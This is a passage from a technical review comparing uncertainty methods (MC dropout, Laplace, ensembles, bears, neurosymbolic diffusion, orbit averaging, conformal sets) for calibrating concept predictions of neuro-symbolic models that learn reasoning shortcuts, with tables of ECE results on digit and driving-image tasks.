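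For MC dropout, they averaged 30 passes, with a dropout rate of 0.5 on the digit tasks. For the Laplace approximation, they put a Gaussian over the weights of the layer that outputs the concepts, set its width from the curvature of the label loss, and averaged 30 samples. The concept scores are linear in these weights, so the sampling problem that Immer and colleagues found in whole networks does not arise. Unlike the usual last-layer version, their code runs the network again for every sample, which made prediction more than ten times slower. The ensembles had five members for the digit tasks and 20 for the driving images.

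The paper describes the training of its ensembles inconsistently. The main text mentions a "knowledge-unaware diversification term", which would push the members apart without using the rules. The appendix says that the code follows the original algorithm of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, which has no such term, and the notes published with Marconato and colleagues' code call the method a standard deep ensemble. It probably was one, but the paper's timings leave some doubt. Training the last member took 1.5 to 3.3 times as long per batch as training a single network, which suggests some extra computation, since the members of a standard ensemble are ordinary networks.

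### Results on digits and driving images

The table gives concept ECE on MNIST-Half. "Familiar" means the digit pairs in the training set, and "new" means all other pairs.

| Method | DeepProbLog, familiar | DeepProbLog, new | Semantic loss, familiar | Semantic loss, new | Logic Tensor Networks, familiar | Logic Tensor Networks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
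| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Laplace | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Concept accuracy on familiar pairs stayed at 42% to 43% with every method, so any improvement came from lower confidence. The problem was not visible in the label predictions, whose ECE on familiar pairs without correction was 0.02 for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks and 0.01 for the semantic loss.

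On familiar pairs, the Laplace approximation with Logic Tensor Networks gave the best result of any of the three methods, a reduction from 0.70 to 0.55, but it also raised label ECE from 0.02 to 0.14. Since the labels were 98% accurate, almost all of that error must come from underconfidence. The Laplace approximation raised label ECE to 0.06 with the other two architectures. Ensembles kept it at 0.01 throughout.

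MNIST-Even-Odd is harder, because the training pairs don't determine the meaning of any digit. DeepProbLog predicted only 71% of the labels correctly, so its results reflect both shortcuts and a failure to learn the task. The semantic loss reached 97% label accuracy but 1% concept accuracy. Its concept ECE was 0.82 without correction, 0.80 with MC dropout, 0.73 with the Laplace approximation and 0.77 with an ensemble.

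On the driving images, the study tested only DeepProbLog. Average concept ECE was 0.84 without correction, 0.83 with MC dropout, 0.85 with the Laplace approximation and 0.79 with the ensemble of 20. The Laplace approximation used the diagonal form here because KFAC needed too much time and memory. It made calibration worse for all three concept groups that the study reports separately. The ensemble's largest gain was on concepts about turning left, where ECE fell from 0.59 to 0.37, but this gain is uncertain because the uncorrected figure had a standard deviation of 0.32 between runs.

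A fourth method, which outputs a normal distribution for each concept instead of a single score, did better on the driving images, with an ECE of 0.68. It helped little on MNIST-Half, with ECEs of 0.64 to 0.70 on familiar pairs.

### The concept ECEs do not add up

If a predictor is nearly certain of everything, its ECE should be about one minus its accuracy. The XOR results of van Krieken and colleagues fit this, with a concept accuracy of 45% and an ECE of 0.55. On MNIST-Half, a concept accuracy of 43% should give an ECE of at most about 0.57, but the 2024 study reports 0.69. For new pairs, the ECE should be at most about 0.61, but the study reports 0.87.

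ECE could exceed this limit if the network had low confidence in the digits it classifies correctly. But it would then also have low confidence in their sums, which is inconsistent with a label ECE of 0.02 on familiar pairs. The appendix gives the usual formula, with the predictions for the two digits pooled, but pooling does not explain the difference.

The driving figures are also odd, because a near-certain predictor of yes-or-no concepts could have an ECE of 0.84 only if it were wrong 84% of the time, far worse than guessing. Perhaps the code scored several concepts together and counted a prediction as right only if every concept was right, but the appendix describes an average over separate concepts.

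The figure for MNIST-Half is not a misprint. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained DeepProbLog ten more times and report concept ECEs of 0.694 for familiar pairs and 0.867 for new ones. But for the driving images they report 0.39 for the same system, less than half the 2024 figure. Their networks were also worse at identifying the driving concepts, with an F1 score of 10%, compared with 34% in 2024. Concept ECEs from these studies are so far apart that they are useful only for comparing methods within one table, and even there the size of a difference may not have its usual meaning.

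### Why varying one network keeps one reading

Training works against MC dropout expressing uncertainty about a concept, which would require different masks to give different readings. The same network reads both images, and in standard dropout each image gets its own mask. Suppose the network reads digits correctly under half the masks and swaps 2 and 3 under the other half. For the pair 2 + 3, the two images would get masks of the same kind only half the time. The rest of the time, the network would read the pair as 2 + 2 or 3 + 3 and get the sum wrong. Training therefore pushes the network towards the same reading under every mask, and averaging over masks at test time cannot recover the other readings.

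The Laplace approximation has a different problem. Weights that produce another reading exist, but they are far from the trained weights, and the loss between them is high. Halfway between the correct reading of MNIST-Half and the shortcut that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, the log loss is 0.69 on every pair that contains one of these digits. If the seven ordered pairs are equally common, this affects 1,680 of the 2,940 training examples and raises the total loss by more than 1,100. The posterior has two separate peaks here, and the Gaussian approximates only the region around one of them.

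Curvature also contains almost no information about whether a second peak exists. Examples of the pair 2 + 2 would rule out both shortcuts, but near the correct reading they would affect the curvature in much the same way as any other pairs the network fits with confidence. The Laplace approximation would therefore give similar uncertainty about a 2 with or without these examples, even though the data settle what a 2 means only when they are included.

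A nearly certain network has low curvature, so the Gaussian can be wide if the prior allows it. Its samples then disturb the concept scores at random instead of switching consistently from one interpretation of the concepts to another. Some probability goes to concept combinations with the wrong sum, so confidence in the labels falls along with confidence in the concepts. This would explain why the Laplace approximation worsened label calibration in the 2024 study while the ensembles did not.

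Better tuning on the usual data would probably not help. Without annotated concepts, a developer can choose the dropout rate or prior width only by how well the model predicts labels. Those predictions are already well calibrated, and random uncertainty about the concepts makes them worse, so tuning favours settings that leave the concepts overconfident. Temperature scaling has the same problem, since a temperature fitted to well-calibrated label predictions will stay close to 1.

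Marconato and colleagues also attribute the failures to the many separate peaks. They add that the models in an average need to disagree about concepts, so covering more of the weight space is not enough.

### When an ensemble can help

An ensemble avoids the limit on independent predictors because it mixes several of them, as van Krieken and colleagues point out. If one member assigns all its probability for a pair of digits to 2 + 3 and another assigns all of it to 3 + 2, their average splits the probability for each digit between 2 and 3 but still gives a sum of 5 a probability of 1.

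This works only if different random starts lead to different readings. On XOR they do, since 11 of the 20 runs learned the swapped digits and nine the correct ones. If new runs split in the same proportion, the probability that all five members of an ensemble agree is

$$0.55^5 + 0.45^5 \approx 0.07.$$

The other 93% of ensembles would contain both readings. The benefit shrinks quickly when training prefers one of them:

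| Share of runs that learn the more common reading | All 5 members agree | All 20 members agree |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

On XOR, a five-member ensemble's average confidence in each digit would be about 0.69 instead of nearly 1, while the ensemble would remain certain of the labels. The average concept ECE would not improve, however. Suppose $k$ of the five members read the digits correctly. If they are the majority, accuracy is 1 and confidence is $k/5$. If they are the minority, accuracy is 0 and confidence is $1 - k/5$. In both cases the ECE is $1 - k/5$, which averages 0.55, the same as for single networks. Tests of shortcut awareness therefore need to report confidence itself, separately for concepts that the data determine and concepts that they don't.

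MNIST-Half seems to be much closer to the bottom of the table. The concept accuracies suggest that nearly every run learned one of the two shortcuts, but they don't show which one. The shortcuts disagree about every 2, 3 and 4, so an ensemble containing both would be less confident about all three digits. If each of five members learned one of the shortcuts at random, concept ECE on familiar pairs would fall by about 0.18 on average under the usual definition, from 0.57 to 0.39. The reported reductions were 0.05 for DeepProbLog, 0.07 for the semantic loss and 0.01 for Logic Tensor Networks. The comparison is rough because the reported scale is unexplained, but it suggests that most members learned the same shortcut.

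Two details in the 2024 paper support this. On new pairs, the ensembles' concept ECE had a standard deviation of 0.13 across repeats for both DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, compared with at most 0.02 for MC dropout and the Laplace approximation. That would happen if only a few ensembles contained a member that disagreed with the others. The researchers' own method trains members to disagree about concepts, and while tuning it they found that the members tended to converge on a single shortcut when disagreement was only weakly encouraged.

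A larger ensemble would not necessarily solve the problem. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), a shortcut-aware predictor should give equal probability to all the concept combinations that the data cannot tell apart. As a plain ensemble grows, its average approaches the frequencies with which training reaches each combination, which may be far from equal. If no run learns the correct digits, adding members will not increase the probability the ensemble gives them.

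### Which readings training selects

Earlier experiments also suggest that training reaches some readings more often than others. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), two of the best runs on MNIST-Even-Odd, one from DeepProbLog and one from Logic Tensor Networks, learned a shortcut that uses only three of the ten digits. These are single runs, but the two systems train differently, so it is plausible that both tend to reuse a few digits.

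Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, compared the wrong concepts that rules allow with those that trained networks produce, using arithmetic tasks with handwritten digits and ten runs per task. The networks took a shortcut, getting the right label from the wrong digits, in 94 cases, and in all of them the correct product was zero. If one digit is 0, misreading the other leaves the product unchanged. Twelve other answers also allowed wrong digits that the networks could have represented, but the networks never produced them. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, all the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead.

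Random misreadings at each network's own error rates would have been concentrated at the same answer, so a special preference in training isn't needed to explain where these errors occur. Such misreadings explain most of the cases but not all, since they would have produced only 6.2 per run and the networks produced 9.4. The excess appeared in all ten runs.

The number of alternative readings the rules allow is therefore a poor guide to how often ensemble members will disagree, because training may produce only a few of the shortcuts a task permits. But Xu's cases were occasional misreadings rather than consistent swaps of meaning, so they don't show how often separate training runs on MNIST-Half would produce different shortcuts.

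### How much the evidence can bear

No independent team appears to have replicated the comparison. Van Krieken and colleagues confirmed in ten-run experiments that uncorrected DeepProbLog and semantic-loss models are overconfident on MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd. However, they did not test MC dropout, the Laplace approximation or plain ensembles, and two of them also worked on the original comparison. The August 2026 revision of Marconato and colleagues' overview of reasoning shortcuts still cites only the 2024 study for how Bayesian methods compare on this problem.

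Apart from those figures, MC dropout and the Laplace approximation seem poorly suited to this task because they would have to move between distant readings to express the right uncertainty. The Laplace results need some caution, since the researchers had to alter a software library not designed for predictors with rules. A version that varied more of the network might behave differently, although a Gaussian around one solution would still describe only one peak of the posterior.

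The case against plain ensembles is weaker because it depends on which readings the members learned, and the 2024 study does not report that. Researchers could investigate this with little compute by training 100 networks on each small digit task, recording the reading that each one learns, and averaging the networks in groups of five and 20. The counts would show whether XOR's nearly even split or MNIST-Half's apparent agreement is more typical.

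## Methods that use the rules to find the right uncertainty

Three methods designed for neuro-symbolic predictors lower confidence in ambiguous concepts much further than MC dropout, the Laplace approximation or plain ensembles. An ensemble method called bears trains its members to make different concept predictions. Neurosymbolic diffusion models predict concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the others. Orbit averaging spreads a single network's output over all the relabellings of the concepts that leave the task labels unchanged. None of the three can reliably identify the correct reading of the concepts, because the task labels contain no information about it. Concept labels provide that information, and in some tasks one or two are enough in principle.

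### The mixture to aim for

A predictor has the right uncertainty if it mixes all the readings that fit the training labels. MNIST-Half has three such readings, which agree about images of 0 and 1 and about every sum in the training set, but disagree about images of 2, 3 and 4.

Marconato and colleagues prove that if the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, any predictor that gets every label right is equivalent to a weighted mixture of such readings. They aim for the mixture with the highest entropy.

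Large tasks have far too many readings to list, but a few can be enough to lower confidence. Two ensemble members that disagree about every ambiguous concept reduce confidence in each concept to 0.5. In MNIST-Half, the two members could each learn a different one of the two shortcuts. The ensemble would then be suitably unsure about an image of a 2, but it would give the correct digit a probability of zero.

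### bears: members that disagree about concepts

Marconato and colleagues named bears after the phrase "be aware of reasoning shortcuts". It trains the members one at a time. Member $t$ maximises the average over the training set of

$$\ln p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\,\text{KL}\Bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Bigr) + \gamma_2\,H\bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The KL divergence rewards concept predictions that differ from the average prediction of the members so far, including the new one. The last term rewards entropy in the new member's concept predictions. The developer chooses the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

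Suppose the first member predicts (3, 2) for the pair 2 + 3 with probability 1. If the second member does the same, its prediction matches the average and the divergence is 0. If it predicts (2, 3) instead, the average gives each prediction a probability of 0.5 and the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Both predictions add up to 5, so the label term is unchanged and training favours (2, 3). Predicting (2, 2) would give the same divergence, but the sum would be wrong and the label term would fall without limit. The rules therefore limit the disagreement to predictions that give the correct label.

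The entropy term made little difference on the digit tasks, where separate predictions leave each member little room for uncertainty, so Marconato and colleagues set its weight to zero. On driving images, where a member can be uncertain about some concepts without affecting the label, they gave it ten times the weight of the disagreement term.

On MNIST-Half, an ensemble of five gave these results:

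| Predictor | Concept ECE, familiar pairs | Concept ECE, new pairs | Label ECE, familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| DeepProbLog with bears | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Semantic loss with bears | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Logic Tensor Networks with bears | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The improvement is much larger than any the three general methods achieved, but the rise in label ECE for DeepProbLog is a drawback. Its labels were still 99% accurate, so the calibration error must be mostly underconfidence. A mixture of readings that each give the right sum would not cause this, so some members must have put probability on wrong sums.

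Confidence fell for every digit except 0. It fell even for 1, although the training data determine how to read images of 1 as well as 0. Marconato and colleagues measured entropy for each digit that the network can output, averaged over all the images. Under one of the shortcuts, the network reads images of 3 as 1, so an output of "1" is uncertain.

On driving images, an ensemble of 20 reduced average concept ECE from 0.84 to 0.58. Label ECE improved slightly, from 0.08 to 0.06, and the F1 score for actions fell from 72% to 70%.

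The method takes considerably more computation than a plain ensemble. On MNIST-Half, training the last of the five members took about seven times as long per batch as training a single DeepProbLog network. The developer also has to tune the weights, because members get labels wrong when pushed too strongly to disagree and use the same shortcut when pushed too weakly.

### Diffusion models: revealing concepts one at a time

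Van Krieken and colleagues let one network represent several readings by making its concept predictions depend on each other. Their neurosymbolic diffusion model starts with every concept hidden. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and any values already revealed, and the algorithm draws and reveals a value for one hidden concept. This repeats until no concept is hidden.

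For the pair 2 + 3, the first digit might be sampled as 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. If it is 4, the network can then put all its probability for the second digit on 1, so the sum is still 5. The researchers repeated this process 1,000 times per input and calculated the probability of each concept value as the share of runs in which it occurred.

Because the true concepts are unknown, the algorithm draws complete combinations of concepts from the model's own predictions and favours those that fit the label. It then hides some of the concepts again and trains the network to restore them. A second loss term rewards correct labels, and a third rewards entropy so that the combinations cover as many interpretations as possible.

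There are two versions of the entropy term. One counts only combinations that fit the label, and the other counts all combinations. On MNIST-Half, the choice made a large difference:

| Method | Concept accuracy, familiar pairs | Concept ECE, familiar pairs | Concept ECE, new pairs | Label accuracy, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 42.8% | 0.694 | 0.867 | 5.8% |
| DeepProbLog with bears | 43.3% | 0.368 | 0.379 | 6.3% |
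| Diffusion, entropy over all combinations | 79.4% | 0.379 | 0.328 | 10.9% |
| Diffusion, entropy over combinations that fit the label | 71.2% | 0.046 | 0.112 | 28.3% |

The best result, an ECE of 0.046, comes partly from higher accuracy. With bears, the concept accuracy of 43% means the ensemble's first choice was wrong for almost every 2, 3 and 4. These digits make up 8 of the 14 in the training pairs, so even a confidence of only 1/3 in each would give an ECE of about 0.19 by the usual definition. A lower ECE requires getting some of the ambiguous digits right or giving probability to digits that no reading allows.

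It is unclear why the diffusion model got more of them right, because the labels fit all three readings equally well. The model would reach 71% accuracy if it read one kind of ambiguous pair correctly (say 2 + 4) and the other wrongly, which makes 10 of the 14 digits correct. DeepProbLog cannot do this, because it reads an image of a 2 the same way whatever the other image shows. The diffusion model's preference must come from the network's design or its training, so there is no reason to expect it to favour the correct reading on other tasks.

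On driving images, bears was better calibrated, with a concept ECE of 0.160 against 0.189 for the diffusion model and 0.389 for DeepProbLog alone. These figures are not comparable with the 0.58 and 0.84 from 2024, because Van Krieken and colleagues found bugs in the code that computed the earlier metrics and rescored the original runs of DeepProbLog and bears. The large drop in both ECE and F1 therefore comes from the scoring, not from different networks. Because both studies used the same runs, their close agreement on MNIST-Half is not an independent replication.

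Diffusion models can also handle much larger problems. In one test, the network had to estimate the cost of crossing each cell of a 30 by 30 map, and a standard algorithm then found the lowest-cost path. With five possible costs per cell, there are $5^{900}$ combinations. The diffusion model found a lowest-cost path 97% of the time, compared with 81% for the best other method that predicts costs in categories. This test used the entropy term over all combinations, because the other version was infeasible at this size. However, this scalable version was no better calibrated than the bears method on familiar MNIST-Half pairs.

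### Orbit averaging: using the symmetry directly

If the rules show exactly which concepts are interchangeable, no further training is needed. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* proposes listing every relabelling of the concepts that leaves all labels unchanged, and averaging one trained network's output over the list:

$$\bar{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1}c \mid x).$$

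Here $G$ is the set of relabellings, $|G|$ is its size, and $g^{-1}$ undoes the relabelling $g$. A set of concept combinations that these relabellings turn into one another is called an orbit, hence the name.

In the XOR task, $G$ has two relabellings, one that leaves the digits alone and one that swaps 0 with 1. Suppose the network gives (1, 0) a probability of 1 for a pair of images. Averaging gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. The confidence in each digit is now 0.5, but the label "different" still has a probability of 1. The method never changes label predictions, because each relabelling only moves probability between combinations with the same label.

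The paper tests a version of XOR in which the concepts are whether each digit is odd or even. Of 20 networks, 11 swapped odd and even. Averaging reduced mean concept ECE from 0.539 to 0.013. A diffusion model reached 0.060, although two of its 20 runs never learned the labels. Two plain ensembles of ten had ECEs of 0.589 and 0.005, and the second did well only because its members happened to split evenly between the correct and swapped meanings.

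In the other test, the network receives one digit from 0 to 5 and learns only which group the digit belongs to: 0 alone, 1 or 2, or 3 to 5. The table also includes the even-spread loss from the earlier XOR comparison.

| Method | Passes through the training data | Label accuracy | Concept ECE on the ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
| Orbit averaging | 4 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
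| Even-spread loss | 4 | 99.5% | 0.054 |
| Diffusion model | 4 | 99.3% | 0.049 |
| Diffusion model | 40 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
| bears, five networks | 20 in total | 99.7% | 0.102 |
| bears, stronger disagreement | 20 in total | 67.8% | 0.185 |

The test almost guarantees that orbit averaging scores best, because the method receives the correct list of relabellings and makes the interchangeable digits equally probable, and the scoring counts a tie between two digits as half right. The version of bears in this test also differs slightly from the original. The comparison shows how much it helps to know the symmetry, but not how well each method would do without that knowledge.

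A low ECE does not prove that the list is right. When the researchers wrongly treated 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2, ECE on the ambiguous digits was 0.009, lower than with the correct list, but label accuracy fell to 83.5%. A list that is too short does less harm. When the list contained only the swap of 1 and 2, those two digits became well calibrated, but the network stayed overconfident about 3, 4 and 5.

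The method fails when the symmetry is only partial. If other evidence made one reading of the XOR digits 90% likely, the correct confidence would be 0.9, but averaging would still give 0.5. Checking label accuracy would not reveal this error, because both readings give the same labels.

MNIST-Half is also a problem for the formula, although the paper does not test it. The formula needs reversible relabellings, and neither shortcut is reversible. One of them maps both 2 and 4 to 3, so the original digit can't be recovered from a 3. The only reversible relabelling of the digits that keeps all the training sums leaves every digit unchanged, so averaging over it has no effect. Rearranging whole pairs of digits would add too much uncertainty, because it would make the network uncertain whether 0 + 1 is (0, 1) or (1, 0), even though the data determine which is correct.

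The number of relabellings can also grow very fast. Ten fully interchangeable concepts have about 3.6 million, and the researchers have not implemented a shortcut for summing over them.

### Conformal sets: a guarantee in place of a probability

Another approach reports a set of possible answers without changing the network's probabilities. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples with known answers to determine how large the set must be.

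For each held-out example, the method computes a score of one minus the probability that the network gave to the true answer. To cover 90% of cases, it sets a threshold so that slightly more than 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new input, it returns the set of all answers whose scores are at or below the threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out examples, this set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 90%, however badly calibrated the network is.

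Bortolotti and colleagues build one set for the label and one for the concepts, then use the rules to remove anything in one set that is inconsistent with everything in the other. For example, if an XOR network has swapped 0 and 1 and is 99% confident, the true digit usually has a score of 0.99. The threshold is therefore about 0.99, and the set for each image contains both digits, which leaves four possible pairs. If the label set contains only "different", the rules reduce these to (0, 1) and (1, 0), the two readings consistent with the labels.

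If each original set misses the truth at most 5% of the time and the rules are correct, both final sets contain the truth at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over inputs, so it would still hold if all the misses fell on pedestrians, for example. Bortolotti and colleagues report high coverage with reasonably small sets on eight image and text datasets, some of them with faulty rules.

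The drawback is that the held-out examples need concept labels. The basic version divides the permitted error among the concepts, so covering 21 concepts together 90% of the time means covering each one about 99.5% of the time. That takes at least 209 labelled examples per concept, because with fewer the method has to include every possible value. A second version avoids dividing the error by using a statistic called an e-value. With either version, a developer who has these labels could also use some of them to correct the network.

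### What concept labels add

Flagging a concept as doubtful does not reveal its true value. With bears, concept accuracy on MNIST-Half stayed at 43%. In the ambulance example, such an ensemble still could not identify the pedestrian, but it could flag a possible confusion between pedestrians and red lights, and the vehicle could then stop or hand over to a person.

Concept labels can rule out shortcuts, and in principle very few are needed when the rules link the concepts closely. In MNIST-Half, how the network reads 2 determines how it reads 3 and 4, so a single image labelled as a 2 rules out both shortcuts. In MNIST-Even-Odd, the training sums link all the even digits to each other and all the odd digits to each other, so one labelled even digit and one labelled odd digit rule out all 35 shortcuts. In practice, a network needs more labels, because it can fit a few labelled images as exceptions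 without changing how it reads the rest.

Labelling all 21 concepts in each of the driving data's 16,000 training images takes 336,000 yes-or-no judgements. Marconato and colleagues therefore tested whether they could use uncertainty to choose which labels to collect. In their task, the network saw three images, each containing three coloured shapes, and had to decide whether the third image followed the same pattern as the first two. The patterns depend only on whether colours or shapes match, so the rules don't determine which colour is red, which shape is a square, or even which property is colour and which is shape.

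The researchers first labelled ten red squares. At least eight readings still fit those labels, because blue could be swapped with yellow, circles with triangles, and colour with shape. Labelling more red squares would not help, but labelling both a red circle and a blue square would leave only the correct one of those eight.

They then labelled ten more objects at a time, choosing those with the highest concept entropy. With bears, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 of these labels, in a training set of about 36,000 objects. Choosing objects by a single DeepProbLog network's uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, and both levelled off at about 75%.

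Better choices may not have caused the whole improvement. Fifty random objects would almost certainly include enough different colours and shapes to rule out the seven wrong readings, so the networks that stalled at 75% probably had trouble generalising from their labels. The bears result also comes from an ensemble of five, while only a single network was trained on randomly chosen objects. A fairer test would train the ensemble on randomly chosen objects too.

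Concept labels also let developers use the ordinary corrections. A developer can hold some labels back, use them to measure concept calibration directly, and fit a temperature to the concept predictions.
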